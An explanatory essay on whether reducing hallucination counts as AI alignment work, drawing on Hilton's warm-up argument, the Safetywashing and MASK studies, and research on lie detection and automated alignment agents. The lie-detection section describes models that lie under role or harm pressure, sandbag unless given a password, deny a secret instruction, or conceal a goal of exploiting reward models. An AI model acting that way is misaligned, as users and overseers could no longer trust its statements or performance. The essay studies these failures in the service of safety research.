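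The article also describes the figure as how often the model hallucinates on factual questions. Voss adds that the model answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. A rate of 4.2 per cent would then apply to at most the other 55 per cent, so the model would have answered no more than 2.3 per cent of all the questions wrongly and left most of the rest unanswered.

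## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over whether reducing hallucination is alignment work

AI developers have a commercial reason to reduce hallucination, since customers want accurate answers. Researchers disagree about whether reducing it also helps with the harder problem of keeping AI systems safe when they are far more capable than today's. The answer affects how the fairly small number of people who work on AI safety should spend their time, and whether a company can present a falling hallucination rate as evidence that its models are becoming safer.

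### Truthfulness as practice for aligning stronger systems

*Truthful AI*, which set out Owain Evans's agenda for truthful and honest AI, treated truthfulness and alignment as separate problems whose solutions would help each other. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on TruthfulQA and WebGPT, tied them more closely together. His *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022) proposed building truthful language models as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

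A good warm-up, in his account, is a problem that researchers could plausibly solve within a few years, that leads to projects that help with aligning AGI, and that resembles AGI alignment in structure. He thought building truthful language models met all three criteria. He defined these models as systems that are useful for many language tasks, are competitive with the best systems of their time, and rarely produce negligent falsehoods, the avoidable false statements that *Truthful AI* aimed to prevent.

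The argument depends mostly on the resemblance between truthful language models and safe AGI. Language models were the closest thing to AGI in the breadth of what they could do. A truthful model would attract few users if it were much less useful than its rivals, and so would a safe AGI. Both have to avoid rare failures, although a single failure could matter far more with AGI. Training on human approval also seemed likely to break down in both cases, because people approve of some wrong answers. Hilton saw early signs of this in WebGPT. He expected researchers to need AI help in judging answers, for instance from models that criticise each other's claims, and people supervising an AGI would probably need it too.

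Hilton chose negligent falsehoods over falsehoods in general because they are clear alignment failures. The model could have recognised that the statement was false, but did not use that ability as its developers wanted. A model that could not have recognised the falsehood probably lacks an ability. Hilton also thought that people would agree about falsehoods more often than about whether an answer was harmful or unhelpful. He admitted that negligence is itself hard to judge, and was willing to count falsehoods that were only plausibly negligent.

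His provisional target was an assistant whose unhedged claims in ordinary use were free of negligent falsehoods 99.9 per cent of the time, and which 90 per cent of AI researchers could not get to state a negligent falsehood within ten messages. The first figure is less strict than it sounds. When asked for detail, the Llama 3 8B model that Huang and Chen trained wrote about 133 claims per answer. At one negligent falsehood per thousand claims, about one in eight answers of that length would contain one.

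Hilton thought this project had an advantage if transformative AI was 10 to 40 years away, used methods like current deep learning and arrived without a sudden jump in ability. He did not claim it was always the best project. He thought the case for it would also be stronger if alignment needed no enormous theoretical advance and if much of the danger came from sources other than power-seeking AI, such as persuasion or deliberate misuse.

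### Objections to the warm-up

Hilton expected some readers to object that making models more truthful is too similar to making them more capable. A more accurate product is worth more money, so other people might do the work anyway, and success might attract investment that speeds up AI development. He replied that a project aimed only at capability would have focused much less on human feedback than WebGPT did. He also thought that people outside the alignment community were unlikely to start working on negligent falsehoods soon.

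Only part of that reply still holds. By 2025, all five companies in Chalkidis's study of developers' documents listed truthfulness among their goals, so general work on accuracy no longer depends on safety researchers. But most tests still count false answers without distinguishing those the model could have avoided, so Hilton's narrower target remains fairly neglected.

Another worry was that WebGPT-style research would encourage developers to give AI systems access to the outside world. Hilton considered this a weak objection. He argued that models need less access to cause harm as they improve, so only severe restrictions would make much difference, and those would hinder research. He preferred to find the risks while the stakes were low, but he advised careful thought before training models on tasks that require them to affect the real world.

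A commenter raised the more fundamental problem that a model might give honest answers to most human questions because they resemble questions in its training data. The remaining questions, which require it to go beyond that data, would contain nearly the whole alignment problem. Researchers who reached 98 per cent honest answers might then conclude that alignment was 98 per cent solved. Hilton agreed that this could happen and that the value of the work might depend on avoiding it. He proposed adversarial training, in which researchers search for tasks that make the model state negligent falsehoods and then train it to do better on them. The commenter objected that adding difficult examples to the training data only extends the range of familiar cases.

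Another commenter suggested that techniques that make a weak AI truthful might stop working on a more intelligent one, much as children outgrow their belief in Santa Claus. Hilton had assumed that gradual progress would let researchers catch serious misalignment early. The commenter could imagine the methods failing under gradual progress and succeeding under sudden progress, so the speed of development might matter less than Hilton supposed.

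The practical case still holds despite these objections, because a warm-up can teach useful skills without solving the final problem. But the objections make it harder to infer from a low hallucination rate that a model will be safe in unfamiliar situations, and Hilton offered no evidence for that inference.

### Whether accuracy improves by itself

If models become more accurate whenever they become more capable, safety researchers add little by working on accuracy. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

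They began with the scores of many models on general tests of capability and reduced them to one number per model. Let $z_{mb}$ be the score of model $m$ on test $b$, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The capabilities score is a weighted sum:

$$c_m = \sum_b w_b\, z_{mb}$$

The weights $w_b$ spread the models out as far as possible, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Statisticians call the result the first principal component. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, this single number captures most of the differences between them.

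Ren, Basart and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the capabilities score with the score on each safety benchmark. For $n$ models, where $d_m$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is the calculation for five made-up models and two made-up safety tests:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | Rank on test Y |
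|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for test X, which gives a correlation of 0.9, and to 26 for test Y, which gives −0.3. Developers could expect scores on X to rise as they build more capable models, whether or not anyone works on safety. Y measures something that capability alone does not seem to improve.

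TruthfulQA scores had a strong positive correlation with the capabilities score, although the benchmark's questions are about popular misconceptions. Ren, Basart and colleagues therefore recommended that safety researchers study honesty, meaning whether a model's statements match its beliefs, instead of truthfulness as such benchmarks measure it.

This is a good reason not to treat a higher TruthfulQA score as safety progress. It is weaker evidence that work on factual accuracy is pointless, because a correlation across models does not show what happens when a developer changes how one model is trained. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. In 2021, larger GPT-3 models did worse on TruthfulQA, so the correlation within that family would have been negative.

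Other findings show that factual accuracy does not always rise with capability. The flagship Olmo 3 model was much better than its predecessor at mathematics but worse at recalling facts. The number of wrong answers is even less closely tied to capability, because it depends on how often a model abstains. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but gave far more wrong answers. A benchmark that reports only the share of right answers would not show this difference, and that share is probably the aspect of factual performance most closely tied to capability.

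### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of honesty along these lines in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask in a situation that gives it a reason to answer falsely, and compare the two answers. In one prompt, the model plays a presidential campaign staffer whose job is to win over voters, and a voter asks whether the candidate kept a promise.

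The neutral answer can be checked against the facts, which gives a separate measure of accuracy. For the opening date of the Eiffel Tower, the four possible results would be:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | Yes | Yes |
| 1889 | 1899 | Yes | No |
| 1899 | 1899 | No | Yes |
| 1899 | 1889 | No | No |

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest under pressure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports, in a summary of MASK, that instructing models to be honest raised their honesty by about 9 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that some of the false answers came from how the models interpreted their role. A model playing a loyal staffer may be doing what the operator asked, but it would still tell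 a voter something false.

MASK supports the proposal to treat honesty as a separate safety goal, but it leaves out much of what people call hallucination. When a model invents the date a village church was built, often nobody is pressing it to lie, and it may have no belief about the date for its answer to contradict. If honesty in this sense replaced truthfulness as a safety goal, such errors would no longer count as safety problems unless the model could tell it was guessing.

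### Whether a hallucinating model knows better

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Large models' estimates matched their accuracy fairly well when the question was in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

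Later experiments support the view that models have some usable information about their own errors. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer twice and withhold answers that disagreed, it withheld many more wrong answers than right ones. The reward for abstaining in *TruthRL* had a similar effect. If the models couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, they would have withheld both at the same rate.

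However, Agnimo and colleagues found that many measures of uncertainty were only weakly linked to hallucination. A model that has learned a popular myth will also repeat it consistently and may be confident each time, so these measures can miss the error.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features, or patterns of activity inside the network, that distinguish names a model recognises from names it does not. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" feature made a chat model decline questions about things it knew, while strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent details about things that did not exist. These results suggest that the features help control whether the model answers.

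*Why AI models hallucinate*, a blog post about similar research on Claude, describes a mechanism that by default produces a response such as "I don't know". When the model recognises a name, a "known entity" feature suppresses that default so that the model can answer. If the model recognises a person's name but has little information about them, the feature can still suppress the default, and the model then makes something up.

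If that account is right, the model has a signal about the person but not about the particular fact. Recognising a famous engineer's name would not indicate whether the model can recall his mother's birthday. The post's conclusion that hallucination is an imbalance in these mechanisms instead of a deep flaw goes too far, because the experiments concern names. A model can also misread a document, repeat a myth or make an arithmetic error.

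How much the model knows determines what kind of failure an error is. Suppose a church opened in 1862 and a model gives the date as 1874:

| What the model represents | Kind of error | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The church opened in 1874 | Ignorance: a sincere mistake | Better data or a search |
| No date, and no sign that the date is missing | Ignorance: an unnoticed gap | A search, or training to detect gaps |
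| No date, and a usable sign that it is missing | Careless guessing | A reward for abstaining |
| The church opened in 1862 | A lie, and deception if it serves to mislead | Training for honesty |

If alignment is defined narrowly, as concerning a system's objectives, only the last row is clearly an alignment failure. Guessing may also be one if training taught the model to favor a confident answer over an honest "I don't know". Hilton's standard covers both rows because the model could have avoided either falsehood. Fixing the first two mostly requires more knowledge or ability, which fits the argument that accuracy is a matter of capability.

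The user sees "1874" in every row. A hallucination rate combines all four kinds of error, so it cannot show how much of the problem is alignment. The results from withholding answers suggest that careless guessing accounts for a substantial share of errors on short factual questions, at least for the models tested. No comparable estimate exists for long answers or summaries.

### When the model does know better

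Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied the last row directly. They define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. In the notation of *Truthful AI*, a model lies if

$$\mathrm{states}(S) \wedge \mathrm{believes}(\neg S)$$

Neither a sincere mistake nor a pure guess meets this condition. A model that guesses 1874 with no belief about the church's date does not believe that 1874 is wrong. But the guess still breaks the strict rule for honesty, which requires a model to state only what it believes. Guessing therefore falls between a mistake and a lie, which helps to explain why people disagree about whether reducing hallucination is alignment work.

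The definition is broad in other respects. It does not require the model to intend to mislead anyone, or to have represented the statement as false when writing it, so a temporary confusion about something the model generally knows counts as a lie. Many errors that most people would call hallucinations could qualify. Wang and colleagues chose the definition because it picks out the false statements that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone. That would matter if a future system knew things that no person could check, because people might still be able to find out whether it was stating what it believed.

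They tested five situations in which versions of Claude gave false or evasive answers:

- **MASK.** The model faced pressure from an assigned role, as in the campaign example.
- **Harm pressure.** The model answered a multiple-choice question correctly when it was asked neutrally, but incorrectly when the user seemed to plan something harmful, such as stealing a neighbour's wifi password.
- **Password lock.** The researchers trained the model to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password.
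- **Secret constraint.** The model followed an encrypted instruction but denied knowing about it.
- **Hidden goal.** The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that aim.

In each case, the researchers looked for evidence that the model had information showing its answer was wrong. Under harm pressure the evidence was clear, because the same model had answered the neutral question correctly. It was less clear for the password-locked model, whose wrong solutions might have been honest mistakes. When the researchers had that model write the user's next message, the imagined user claimed there was an error after 77 per cent of the wrong solutions, but also after 40 per cent of the correct ones. The model apparently had some information about its errors, but it also often flagged correct solutions as wrong.

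Before any intervention, the models were honest 27 per cent of the time on average. The figure was low partly because the harm-pressure questions were chosen so that the original model always answered them falsely. Fine-tuning on honest responses to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised the average to 52 per cent, and adding a special prompt raised it to 65 per cent. The best combination reached about 80 per cent or more in three of the situations, but it recovered only 58 per cent of the unlocked model's performance in the password test, and the hidden goal was the hardest to bring out.

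The training contained no answers to the test questions, so the models could not have learned the missing facts from it. Fine-tuning on other unrelated data helped much less, which makes it unlikely that the models had just forgotten how to lie. This is good evidence that a model can become more truthful without becoming more knowledgeable, and it partly answers the objection that truthfulness is only capability. It applies only where the model already has the knowledge, because honesty training cannot supply facts the model never learned.

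Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies by showing a model its own statements and asking whether they contained anything false. They measured success by the chance that a false response would get a higher suspicion score than an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Simple questioning scored 0.82, and using the model trained for honesty raised this to 0.88. Methods that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse. In one test, adding a vector meant to increase honesty scored only 0.54.

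Most of the detectors flagged around 5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses to ordinary requests, and some of these contained real inaccuracies. The researchers think 5 per cent could be close to the true rate of dishonest responses, but they could not confirm it. Their definition of lying includes everyday mistakes that the model would identify if asked, which most other definitions would class as hallucinations. Such mistakes are much less alarming than a hidden goal, so a single rate of "dishonesty" that combines the two could mislead people, as a single rate of hallucination could.

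### Hallucination as one of ten alignment failures

By 2026, some safety researchers counted hallucination as an alignment failure. Chen and colleagues used AI agents as automated alignment researchers, which invented and tested ways to train other models. The study covered ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks. Four of them concern false or unsupported statements, and the study treats these as separate problems. The last column shows what share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the best method closed.

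| Failure | Behaviour | Model to be improved | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of signalling a lack of knowledge | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |
| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |

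In this scheme, hallucination means unfaithfulness to a source, and guessing the date of a church would count as concealing uncertainty. This separates errors more clearly than a single hallucination rate does, but the categories overlap somewhat. The instructions for the hallucination task also required the model to keep a correct, supported verdict when a user pushed back, which is close to resisting sycophancy.

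For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, received a score and tried again. Agents could see each other's results but not the test questions. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, so a gain could not come from copying Claude's behaviour.

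The agents optimised scores on five tests for hallucination, drawn from two sources. Two tests used RAGTruth, with its marked summaries and answers, and three used LLM-AggreFact, a collection for checking claims against documents. For each test $b$, the study calculated

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{\mathrm{score}_b - \mathrm{baseline}_b}{1 - \mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the five values and takes the fifth root. This punishes a method that neglects one test. A result of 40 per cent could mean that a method closed 40 per cent of the gap on every test, or 60 per cent on four of them and only 8 on the fifth. Llama-3.2-3B started at 0.577 on the main RAGTruth test, so closing 40 per cent of that gap would bring it to about 0.75. A quarter of the possible score would still be missing.

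The agents' leading method also beat the original model on SummEdits, which the agents had never seen and which tests whether summaries are consistent with their documents. A selected method kept its advantage on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These checks matter because methods tuned to a single benchmark transferred badly. In a separate experiment on another failure, one such method closed 71 per cent of the gap on the test it was tuned for and 2 per cent on a second test, and it made the model worse on a third.

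The study also bears on the claim that safety scores merely follow capability. Anthropic says in its summary that the agents' fixes did not degrade general capabilities, but the detailed results for hallucination show a drop of 9.5 to 12 points on a test of following precise instructions. The drop passed the study's check, which could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The model's gain in faithfulness to its sources is hard to explain as a general increase in capability, because the model apparently became worse at following precise instructions. The drop also suggests that the method had a downside users would notice.

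The models' small size limits what can be concluded from these results. A model with 3 billion parameters may make unsupported claims because it misreads a passage that a larger model would understand easily. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also picked a model with plenty of room to improve, which makes large gains more likely. Stronger models can make quite different errors. In *HalluHard*, models with web search nearly always cited real sources but often claimed more than those sources supported, and training on short passages may not fix that. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks.

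They also ran the agents on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but those experiments did not score hallucination separately. An automated audit scored ten kinds of behaviour together, including misinformation and deception. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable method closed 11.8 per cent of the gap for misinformation, compared with 22.9 for deception and 42.5 for concealing uncertainty. Another method scored higher but was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. It closed only 17.8 per cent of the gap for misinformation, its smallest gain on any of the ten behaviours.

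One would expect this pattern if training can easily teach a model to report its beliefs and doubts but cannot as easily give it correct beliefs. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and one automated judge, and the starting scores differed between behaviours. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the overall gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. That result combined all ten failures, so it does not show how much of the improvement, if any, came from fewer unsupported claims.
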